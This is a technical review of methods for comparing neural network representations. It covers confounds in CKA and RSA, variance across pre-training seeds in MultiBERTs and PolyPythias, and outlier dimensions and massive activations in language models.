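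Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, address artefacts that come from the inputs themselves. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so two networks can have matching tables of similarities without having learned anything in common. The method calculates a table of similarities between the raw inputs, $K^0$, and uses linear regression to remove it from each network's table $K$:

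$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

CKA or RSA then compares the two remainders. CKA first requires an adjustment, because a remainder may no longer be a valid table of inner products.

They illustrated the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 20 photographs. Two networks with large random noise added to every weight had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. After the regression, the noisy pair scored 0.43 and the related pair scored 0.72, which is the expected order. Twenty inputs are very few for ordinary CKA, so chance may also have inflated the original scores.

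In a language test, they fine-tuned copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentence pairs. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model if its language was more similar to English, and measured that similarity by how poorly a classifier could tell the two languages apart. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. The test covered only four languages, so this result is not a general estimate of the correction's effect. Another test related the similarity of 50 image classifiers to their accuracy on corrupted photographs. In that test, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

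The regression worked best in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks of ResNet-18, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs of trained networks from randomised ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28%, depending on how the researchers had randomised the weights. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than a few. The regression assumes that input similarity simply adds to the rest of a table, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this may no longer hold in deeper layers. In a study of language models, a table based on text length or token position could replace $K^0$, but the correction can remove only what the researcher has measured.

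In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) focus mainly on unmeasured features of the stimuli. They showed that two systems can have a high RSA score even if they process their inputs in fundamentally different ways. In their simplest simulation, each stimulus is a point in a two-feature space. One system measures similarity by the distance between points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin.

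Suppose birds lie near (3, 0) and bicycles near (0, 3). The two categories are far apart in both distance and angle, so both systems separate them and their RDMs correlate strongly. Now suppose dogs lie near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (4, 4). The first system still separates the categories, but the second represents them as almost identical because they lie in the same direction. The RDMs now correlate weakly, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". They argue that the category structure of common image datasets makes such errors likely, and that regression may fail to prevent them because the relevant confounds are often unknown.

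The same can happen with text. If the news articles in a test set are long and the social media posts are short, a model whose dominant direction encodes length and a model whose dominant direction encodes topic will have similar RDMs. A permutation baseline would show only that the similarity is far above chance. To tell whether the two models encode the same property, a researcher needs texts in which length and topic vary independently.

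## The view that pre-training should be repeated with several seeds

Some researchers argue that comparing models trained under different conditions requires several complete pre-training runs per condition, identical except for the seed. Suppose a researcher trains one language model on news and another on fiction, and finds a CKA of 0.80 between their middle layers. A shuffled baseline can show that the two models' representations are related, but not why they differ. The difference in corpus may be the reason the score is below 1, but two models trained on the same news articles from different seeds wouldn't score 1 either. If they also score 0.80, the corpus has had no visible effect.

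### One model is a single draw

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing initial weights and the loss function. An experiment on one copy of BERT supports a conclusion about that copy, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the procedure, for which one copy is a sample of size one.

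A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $x$ be any property of a trained model, such as its anisotropy or the similarity of two of its layers. Under condition $c$, a run gives $x=\mu_c+\varepsilon$, where $\mu_c$ is the average over all possible seeds and $\varepsilon$ is the accident of this run, with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two single models is then

$$x_1-x_2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

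and the accidental part has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, two runs of the same procedure typically differ by about 0.07, so an observed difference of 0.10 between two conditions is weak evidence of an effect. Testing the models on more inputs doesn't help. A million sentences would determine $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost exactly, but both would still contain the accidents of their runs.

Runs of the same procedure can differ considerably. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes from ten seeds each and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

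$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ between seeds was about 0.5. If a question has four equally common answers, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means two models agree 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, so two runs can be equally accurate and still disagree on more than a third of such questions. The runs are therefore not interchangeable, although agreement between answers doesn't measure representational similarity.

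### Why new fine-tuning seeds do not suffice

Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, and many studies stop there. But every fine-tuned copy starts from the same pre-trained weights. Write a score as $\mu+p+f$, where $p$ depends on the pre-training run and has variance $P$, and $f$ depends on the fine-tuning run and has variance $F$. The average over $S$ pre-training runs, with $T$ fine-tuning runs for each, has variance

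$$\frac{P}{S}+\frac{F}{ST}$$

With a single pre-trained model, $S$ is 1 and the variance never falls below $P$, however large $T$ becomes. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the average over 100 fine-tuned copies of one model has a standard error of 0.050. With ten pre-trained models fine-tuned once each, the standard error is 0.022. The 100 copies differ only in $f$, so a researcher who treats them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.005, a tenth of the true value.

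Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only moderately, so models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to keep its anisotropy, with the dominant dimensions at the same coordinates. High similarity between these models therefore partly reflects their common origin, and it can't show whether a new pre-training run would produce the same dominant dimensions. For example, the 100 models that Ding and colleagues tested on HANS were all fine-tuned from one pre-trained BERT, so their differences come only from fine-tuning.

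Fine-tuning doesn't erase the differences between pre-training runs either. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 BERT models that differed only in pre-training seed. For each layer, they trained an invertible neural network to map one model's sentence vectors onto another's, and measured the distance that remained. This distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. After fine-tuning, the early layers were as close as before, but the distance in the late layers reached 0.12. Ren and colleagues conclude that if the models differ, researchers should check findings from one BERT on models with other seeds.

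The contrast between layers may be partly an effect of scale. The Euclidean distance is not divided by the size of the activations, so it grows if a layer's vectors are longer or if a few dimensions have very large values, both of which are common in late layers. Scale may also partly explain Ren and colleagues' finding that attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, differ between seeds by only 0.0002 to 0.0004, since these weights are small to begin with.

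### What can be averaged over runs

Averaging activations across runs fails because each run has its own basis. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, demonstrated this with the image classifier ResNet-18, which they trained from three seeds. For each of the 512 features in the layer before the output, they correlated its values across test images in one run with its values in another. They call the average of these correlations the per-dimension reliability.

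| Agreement between seeds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension reliability, raw coordinates | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Per-dimension reliability after Procrustes alignment | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Correlation of distances between images | not measured | 0.823 |
| Linear CKA | 0.924 | 0.852 |

Dimension 17 of one run is almost unrelated to dimension 17 of another, but the same features match closely after the rotation that best aligns the two runs. Li and Ni fitted the rotation on half of the test images and measured reliability on the other half, so overfitting can't explain the improvement.

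The cause is that the loss doesn't depend on the basis. The network's output is $Wh+c$, where $h$ is the vector of features. For any rotation $Q$, rotated features combined with counter-rotated weights give the same output:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh)+c=Wh+c$$

The symmetry is only approximate in ResNet-18, because its activation function makes every feature non-negative and most rotations would create negative values.

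In language models, dominant dimensions that lie along single coordinates show that some axes have a special role. But which coordinates these are is arbitrary, because renumbering the dimensions consistently throughout a Transformer doesn't change its output. Suppose ten models each have one dimension with a mean of 50, at a different coordinate in each model. Averaging their raw vectors gives ten dimensions with a mean of 5, a geometry that none of the models has.

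Similarity scores and RDMs avoid the problem because they don't refer to coordinates, and each cell of an RDM describes the same pair of inputs in every run. If the RDMs contain Euclidean distances, a run with larger activations would dominate the average, so the researcher should first put the RDMs on a common scale.

Averaging RDMs is different from averaging scores. Suppose that each run's RDM consists of a pattern common to all runs and a part of its own that is unrelated to the rest. The correlation $r$ between the RDMs of two runs is then the share of variance that belongs to the common pattern. For the average of $K$ runs, this share follows the Spearman–Brown formula, which Li and Ni use for measurements that vary with the seed:

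$$\rho_K=\frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.7, averaging ten runs raises the share to 0.96. The correlation with an outside target, such as a brain recording, rises with the square root of this share. A single run would on average reach 84% of the common pattern's correlation with the target, while the averaged RDM would reach 98%. An averaged RDM can therefore match a target better than any of the models that went into it. The averaged RDM describes what the procedure tends to produce, whereas the average of the separate scores describes how well a typical model matches the target. Both averages keep any artefacts common to all the runs.

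### The standard error of an average over pairs

$K$ models form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but, as in the ReSi benchmark, these are not independent observations. A model with an unusual geometry lowers all $K-1$ of its scores at once. A simple way to describe this is to give each model an effect of its own:

$$s_{ij}=\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of models $i$ and $j$, $\mu$ is the mean, $a_i$ is the effect of model $i$ with variance $A$, and $e_{ij}$ is a residual that belongs to the pair alone, with variance $R$. When the researcher averages all pairs, each model effect enters with weight $2/K$, and the variance of the average $\bar{s}$ is

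$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{4A}{K}+\frac{2R}{K(K-1)}$$

The residuals contribute less to the standard error as the number of pairs grows, but the contribution of the model effects falls only as the number of models grows. The table shows the standard error if both standard deviations are 0.05, and the value a researcher would get by treating the pairs as independent.

| Models | Pairs | Standard error | If the pairs were independent |
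|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

With ten models, the mistaken calculation makes the result look two and a half times as precise as it is. About 95% of the true variance comes from the model effects, so more accurate similarity scores for the same ten models would barely reduce it.

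A comparison between two conditions, with $K$ models in each, gives $K^2$ pairs. If the model effects have variances $A_1$ and $A_2$ in the two conditions, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{A_1+A_2}{K}+\frac{R}{K^2}$$

With ten models per condition and the same standard deviations as before, the standard error is 0.023, compared with 0.087 for one model per condition. In the news and fiction example, the researcher would compare the average similarity between models trained on different corpora with the average similarity between models trained on the same corpus. The difference is the estimated effect of the corpus.

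In practice, $A$ and $R$ are unknown. Sellam and colleagues propose a resampling method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for a related problem, estimating a model family's average performance. It draws a new set of seeds and a new set of test examples, both with replacement, recalculates the average and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages estimates the combined error from the choice of seeds and test examples. The same method works for similarity scores if the researcher resamples whole models instead of pairs. If a model is drawn twice, the researcher has to leave out its comparison with itself, because that score of 1 would inflate the average.

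The Multi-Bootstrap can also use paired designs. Suppose a researcher tests whether a change in fine-tuning affects a score by applying both versions of fine-tuning to the same ten pre-trained models. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the two versions correlate at 0.8 across models, the average difference has a standard error of 0.010. With ten separate models for each version, the standard error would be 0.022, and reducing it to 0.010 would take fifty models per version. Pairing isn't possible when the factor under study is part of pre-training, such as the corpus or the training objective, because the two conditions then share no pre-trained model.

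### What repeated runs have shown

The benefit of repeated runs is clearest in a study comparing language models with brain activity. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded functional MRI from 102 adults learning a small artificial language, and trained two-layer GPT-style models on the same language. A prediction model learned to predict the next token, a feedback model learned to judge grammaticality from correct answers, and a reward model learned the same judgement from rewards. They used RSA to find where in the brain the models' RDMs matched the recordings, and repeated the analysis with ten independently initialised runs of each model.

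The RDMs of two runs with the same objective but different seeds correlated at 0.70 to 0.78 on average, while those of the prediction model and the feedback model correlated at only about 0.08 in both layers. The comparison between seeds shows that random variation in training accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.08 and 1.

Brain maps from two runs of the prediction model correlated at 0.87 in the first layer and 0.86 in the second. For the feedback model, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.13, even though its RDMs were slightly more consistent than the prediction model's. In the main analysis, the feedback model's second layer matched activity in the brain's language regions and default mode network. When Yang and colleagues averaged the RDMs of the ten runs, the match was significant in the first layer but no longer in the second. They advise caution about the location and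 layer of the feedback model's alignment, which a single run would have given them no reason to doubt.

A likely explanation is that the pattern that the feedback model's RDMs share across seeds has little relation to the brain recordings, so the weak correlations with those recordings depend mostly on what is peculiar to each run. Even when the RDMs agree closely, a conclusion drawn from them may therefore not hold for another seed.

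For the reward model, the ten runs instead make a missing effect harder to dismiss as bad luck in a single run. Their averaged RDM matched no brain region significantly, although the models reached a mean peak accuracy of 96% and their RDMs were about as consistent as the others.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much the required number of runs depends on what the researcher measures. Solved for $K$, it gives the number of runs that an average needs to reach a reliability of $\rho$:

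$$K=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The next table applies the formula to the first-layer figures of Yang and colleagues.

| Quantity | Correlation between two runs | Reliability of a ten-run average | Runs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDM, prediction model | 0.710 | 0.96 | 4 |
| RDM, feedback model | 0.762 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Brain map, prediction model | 0.868 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Brain map, feedback model | 0.113 | 0.56 | 71 |

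The assumption that each run's map combines a common part and an independent part fits the prediction model well. It implies, given the correlation of 0.868 between two runs, that a single run's map should correlate at 0.924 with the average map of the other nine, and Yang and colleagues report 0.925. The figure of 71 runs is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the feedback model's correlation is 0.003 to 0.224. The required number could be as low as 32 or as high as 3,000.

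At the other extreme, some results hardly vary between runs. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained language models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text. Some of the models were first trained on formal logic, bracket languages or simple algorithms. The researchers used CKA to compare every layer of a model with every other layer. Blocks of similar layers formed during training, and they were clearest in the model trained first on logic. That model also differed most from the conventionally trained one, particularly in layers 4 to 9.

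A grid of this kind summarises broad features of a network's depth and may need very few seeds. If the grids of two runs correlate above 0.99, one run has a reliability above 0.99 and a second adds almost nothing. But such a high correlation would not show whether the blocks are clearer in one condition than in another, because all the grids could have nearly the same pattern, with differences between conditions no larger than those between seeds. Layer-by-layer comparisons between conditions also need their own reference, the CKA of two conventionally trained models in the same layers.

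Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children who lose their first language after international adoption. To find traces of the lost language, they compared the models' RDMs for 500 speech samples. Pairs of models trained on the same language from different seeds set the upper bound of similarity, and pairs trained on different languages set the lower bound. A score between these bounds is easier to interpret than a raw correlation, because both bounds include the similarity that comes from the architecture and the stimuli.

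The models that had switched from German to French remained closer to German models than purely French models were. This trace of German was 8.3% in the four earliest layers (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). But models that had started with English, a related language, also had a trace of German, of 6.3% (2.4% to 10.2%). With three seeds, the difference of two percentage points is well within the uncertainty. Plantinga and colleagues acknowledge that RSA can't separate the effect of German from that of Germanic languages in general. To separate them, they rely on another experiment, in which models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models without early exposure, and kept an advantage over models that had started with a related language.

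### Two public collections of repeated runs

Few research groups can afford to pre-train ten or more language models for one experiment, so most depend on collections that others have released. MultiBERTs, by Sellam and colleagues, contains models from 25 pre-training runs of a 12-layer BERT. PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, extends the Pythia family of text-generating models to ten runs at each of five sizes.

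| | MultiBERTs | PolyPythias |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | BERT | Pythia, which sees only earlier text, like GPT-2 |
| Runs | 25 | 50, with ten at each size |
| Size | 12 layers, 768 dimensions | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters |
| What varies | initial weights and order of the data | initial weights and composition of the batches |
| Length of training | 2 million steps of 256 sequences | 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences |
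| Saved stages of training | 28 extra stages for each of five runs | 154 for every run |

In PolyPythias, the seed changes the content of the training sequences as well as their order. The training software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so runs with different seeds learn from sequences with different boundaries and neighbouring documents. In both collections, the seed changes the initial weights and the data at the same time, so a difference between two runs can't be traced to either the initial weights or the data alone.

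Changing the seed leaves everything else fixed, including the architecture and the source of the text. An average over the 25 models in MultiBERTs therefore supports a claim about this way of training BERT, but not about Transformers or language models in general. Even the original BERT differs somewhat from these models. Its performance was within their range on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues attribute this to a combination of chance and small differences in the training setup.

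PolyPythias also shows that some runs go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found that only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss. A researcher who picks two of the ten runs at this size at random has a 38% chance of including at least one of them. In an average over all ten, they affect 17 of the 45 pairs. Each model's mean similarity to the others is therefore worth reporting next to the overall average, so that a failed run is visible.

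For the remaining runs, van der Wal and colleagues report that representations are similar across seeds. They trained classifiers on the models' activations for seven tasks, such as recognising parts of speech, names and sentiment. The accuracy and efficiency of these classifiers followed nearly the same course in all of these runs, and so did the rate at which the classifiers changed during training. This shows that different seeds make similar information available at similar times, but their RDMs and dominant directions may still differ, because a linear classifier can compensate for large differences in scale.

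### Cost, and whether small models can stand in for large ones

The main objection to repeated pre-training is the amount of computing it requires. One run of MultiBERTs took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, and Sellam and colleagues estimate its emissions at 250 kg of CO₂ equivalent. The whole collection needed 25 times as much computing. Later studies can reuse the models if their question concerns seeds, but anyone who wants to test a new corpus or training objective has to train new ones.

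PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters because its creators chose more seeds and more saved stages over larger models. As a rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. So on the same text, ten runs at 410 million parameters take about as much compute as one run at 4 billion, and a single run of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia takes as much as 29 runs at 410 million. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten larger models, with the architecture of Llama-2-7B, on 210 billion tokens each, but did not make the saved stages public.

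The objection would be less serious if seeds had the same effect in small and large models. Van der Wal and colleagues think that small models are a reliable guide to large ones, since the classifiers' results followed similar trajectories at all five sizes. But some of their other findings suggest otherwise. Accuracy dropped in the later part of training at every size except the largest. They connect this with earlier work on saturation, a problem of small models whose representations have too few dimensions for the output layer they feed into. This geometric difference between small and large models could affect similarity scores. The loss spikes occurred only at the largest size, so training only the smaller models would not have revealed them.

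Rivière and Trott (2025) illustrate the problem with ambiguous words in *Start Making Sense(s)*. They measured the cosine distance between a word's contextual embeddings in sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". These distances explained 15% of the variation in human ratings of relatedness when they came from the 14-million-parameter Pythia, and 52% when they came from the 410-million-parameter one, which is 92% of what the largest Pythia achieved.

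The two smaller models also seemed to work differently. Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads (components that draw information from earlier tokens) that connect the ambiguous word with the word that clarifies it. In the 14-million-parameter model, these heads were sensitive to the clarifying word's position and part of speech, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were more robust to such changes. Rivière and Trott repeated their analysis of the small model's training on all of its seeds, which guards against results peculiar to one run. But consistency across seeds at that size can't show that larger models use the same mechanism.

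Whether a study needs repeated runs also depends on its purpose. An auditor who wants to know how one released model represents a topic needs to examine only that model, not others trained with different seeds. A claim that a training method changes representations requires several runs, which may be unaffordable for very large models. In that case, a researcher can estimate the variances $A$ and $R$ from small models and use them to judge a difference between two large models, each trained once. This is better than assuming that the seed has no effect, but it could underestimate the uncertainty if larger models are less stable, as the two failed runs at 410 million parameters suggest they might be.

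## Whether the dominant structure is irrelevant to the model

Repeated pre-training can show that every run develops a dominant direction, but not whether the models depend on it. Researchers who delete such a direction before comparing representations assume that it is irrelevant to their question. Timkey and van Schijndel's ablations gave some support to this assumption for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. But in other layers, and in many newer models, researchers have found dominant dimensions that contribute substantially to the model's computation.

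### What models lose without their outliers

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a few outlier dimensions that recur throughout BERT's layers. They zeroed the layer-normalisation scaling factors and biases for those dimensions, which changes fewer than one parameter in a million. BERT then became much worse at predicting hidden words and at the tasks they had fine-tuned it for. The effect appeared in all six BERT-type models they examined, and to varying degrees in ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2.

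In *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of a token's outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa correlated with how common the token was in the pre-training text. The outliers also strongly affected attention heads in which most tokens attend to the same special token, such as a separator. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that BERT fails without its outliers because it can no longer focus on these special tokens, though they could not exclude other explanations. If they are right, BERT needs the outliers, but the outliers would still be an artefact in a study of word meaning because they would make equally common words look alike.

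In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight text-generating models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and checked its prediction of the next token. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median size across the passages was among the largest 1% of all activation values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand.

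| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers set to zero | Accuracy, all other dimensions set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
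| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

Six of the eight models lost between 5 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

In most of these models, the outliers favour common words. A model's score for a token $t$ is a sum over the dimensions of the last layer, $\sum_i h_i U_{ti}$, where $h_i$ is the activation in dimension $i$ and $U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token. For the tokens that Pythia's outliers favour most, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to this sum as the other 5,084 dimensions. With only the outliers active, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Removing the outliers raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116, and lowered the correlation between a token's frequency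 and how often Pythia predicted it from 0.70 to 0.53. When a rarer word fits the context, the other dimensions can outweigh the outliers.

OPT and Stable-12B are exceptions. OPT's four outliers are the most extreme in the study, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean, yet their contributions to the score of the token they favour add up to almost nothing. So a dimension's size is not enough to tell whether a model relies on it. Without its outliers, Stable-12B lost more accuracy than any other model, but it also predicted far fewer distinct tokens, so its outliers probably have a different function.

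### How a dimension can be vital but uninformative

Setting a dimension to zero removes two things at once. Write its value for a given input as

$$h_i=m_i+\delta_i$$

where $m_i$ is the mean over all inputs and $\delta_i$ is this input's deviation from it. When the next layer multiplies $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$, the product $w_i m_i$ is the same for every input and acts as a fixed bias. Removing it can throw off all later calculations. But a constant carries no information about which input the model received, so it can't explain why the model treats two inputs differently.

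In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They studied massive activations, which are single extreme values at particular tokens. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. Up to four of them are massive, the largest around 2,000, and these always lie in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has two massive activations, both at the first token. Sun and colleagues set the massive activations either to zero or to their average values at the layer where they first appear. The table gives the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and on average accuracy across five benchmarks.

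| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four massive activations to zero makes the smaller model fail, but fixing them at their means does not hurt its performance. The models need these activations as constants, and the variation in their values has no measurable effect on performance.

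CKA, CCA and centred Procrustes distance subtract $m_i$ and depend only on $\delta_i$, so the relevant ablation for these measures is replacing a dimension with its mean. Zeroing the dimension also removes the mean, which the measures already discard. A large loss of accuracy after zeroing therefore doesn't show that a correction would delete anything the model uses to tell inputs apart, because removing a constant preference for common words would cause much the same loss. This limits what we can conclude from the results of Kovaleva and colleagues and of Macocco and colleagues, who zeroed the dimensions.

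An activation that varies little relative to its mean can still dominate a centred measure. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The second largest has a standard deviation of 83, compared with roughly 0.5 for values elsewhere in the layer. In a study that compared only first tokens, these two dimensions would hold about 96% of the total variance. CKA would then mostly reflect fluctuations that the model does not need, and deleting the two dimensions from the comparison would be a good correction.

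However, if 1% of the inputs are first tokens and the rest are ordinary ones, the same two dimensions hold about 99% of the variance, and CKA mostly reflects which tokens come first. The model depends on this difference, because its performance collapses if the first token loses its massive values. But the difference doesn't reflect meaning, so a researcher interested in meaning can leave the first tokens out.

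Results for massive activations don't necessarily apply to other outliers. Sun and colleagues also searched the two LLaMA2 models for dimensions that are large across many tokens and layers. They found 10 in one model and 25 in the other, and none of these held massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers they studied.

### Whether models need this particular structure

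Sun and colleagues explain massive activations by their effect on attention. Once these activations appear, later tokens attend mostly to the tokens that have them, which adds a nearly fixed bias to the attention output. When the researchers trained models with extra attention inputs designed to supply such a bias, the models did not develop massive activations. This suggests that a model needs the bias but could get it in another way.

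*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different architectural change, giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel from which they produced their answers. The massive activations reappeared in the new channel, again at the first token and in fixed dimensions, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them larger. The paper interprets this as evidence that they have a function. The two results are compatible, since a separate channel for answers doesn't provide the attention bias that the extra inputs did.

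Other recent work suggests that massive activations have both benefits and costs. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that massive activations grow during pre-training along with a model's resistance to deliberately disturbed inputs. In their account, the large values keep activations away from points where the network's response changes abruptly. The pre-training evidence is a correlation, which is weaker than evidence from an intervention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that tokens with massive activations keep almost the same vector from layer to layer, whatever the input. Loosening this consistency improved performance on several tasks, so the structure that training produces isn't necessarily the best for the model.

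*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single input channel of one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations, and that the channel's position is fixed in each model. A small difference in that channel can therefore put two tokens on opposite sides of the threshold for massive activations and leave them far apart in later layers.

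### When the top component is the signal

Even a correction that leaves the model's biases intact can remove the difference under study. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured last-layer activations for 256 harmful requests and 256 ordinary instructions in three models. They compared the difference between the two class averages with the first principal component of all the activations. The cosine was 0.99 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.92 in Gemma-2-9B. Removing a component whose cosine with the class difference is $c$ leaves $1-c^2$ of the squared distance between the class averages, which is 2% in the first two models and 15% in the third. Removing the first component would therefore make the two classes look nearly identical.

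Centring would not have caused this loss, because the average activation for ordinary instructions had a cosine of only 0.11 to 0.22 with the first component. The common mean and the direction of greatest variance are separate structures in these models, so even if removing one is harmless, removing the other may not be.

The choice of inputs partly explains the result. If a share $p$ of the inputs belongs to one class and $\Delta$ is the difference between the class averages, the covariance of the whole sample is

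$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{within}}+p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

With classes of equal size, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If only 1% of the inputs were harmful requests, it would be 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, and another direction might be dominant. So a direction can be dominant because the researcher chose inputs that differ along it. It is safer to estimate the components on a broad sample of other text and to check that they don't separate the classes of interest.

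### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

The class difference had a large variance and mattered to the comparison. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that equally important features can have very different variances. They trained networks to output several properties of each input separately. The properties were statistically independent and each determined exactly one output, so they were equally important by design.

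In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. For each feature $f$, the researchers measured the share of variance in the layer before the output that a linear prediction from the feature accounts for:

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_f f(x)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

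Here $\phi(x)$ is the centred activation vector for input $x$, and $W_f$ contains the best-fitting weights. The network reached perfect accuracy on both features, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature.

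The order of learning explained part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap shrank, but the easy feature still dominated. A feature's variance also depended on how common it was in the training data and, in a Transformer, on its position in the output sequence. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or even reversed these patterns, so researchers can't correct for them with a fixed rule.

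This imbalance also affects CKA. If a network represents only these two features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one, its CKA is 0.995 with a network that has only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that has only the hard feature. Removing the first principal component would not solve the problem, because it would delete the easy feature, which the network also computes.

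These experiments used controlled tasks with a known set of equally important features, and no such list exists for a real language model. They still show that researchers cannot, in general, infer a direction's importance from its variance, whether they want to keep the high-variance directions or discard them.

### Same function, different representation

Two networks can compute the same function with different dominant directions, as the earlier example of copied coordinates showed. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied linear networks with two layers of weights and divided those that reach the lowest possible training error into four groups. Two groups allow almost any hidden representation, and in these, RSA between networks gained and lost statistical significance even though what each network computed did not change. The other two groups are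 the networks with the smallest possible weights and those with the smallest possible hidden activations. In these, the task and the training data fix the table of similarities between inputs, and RSA gave stable results.

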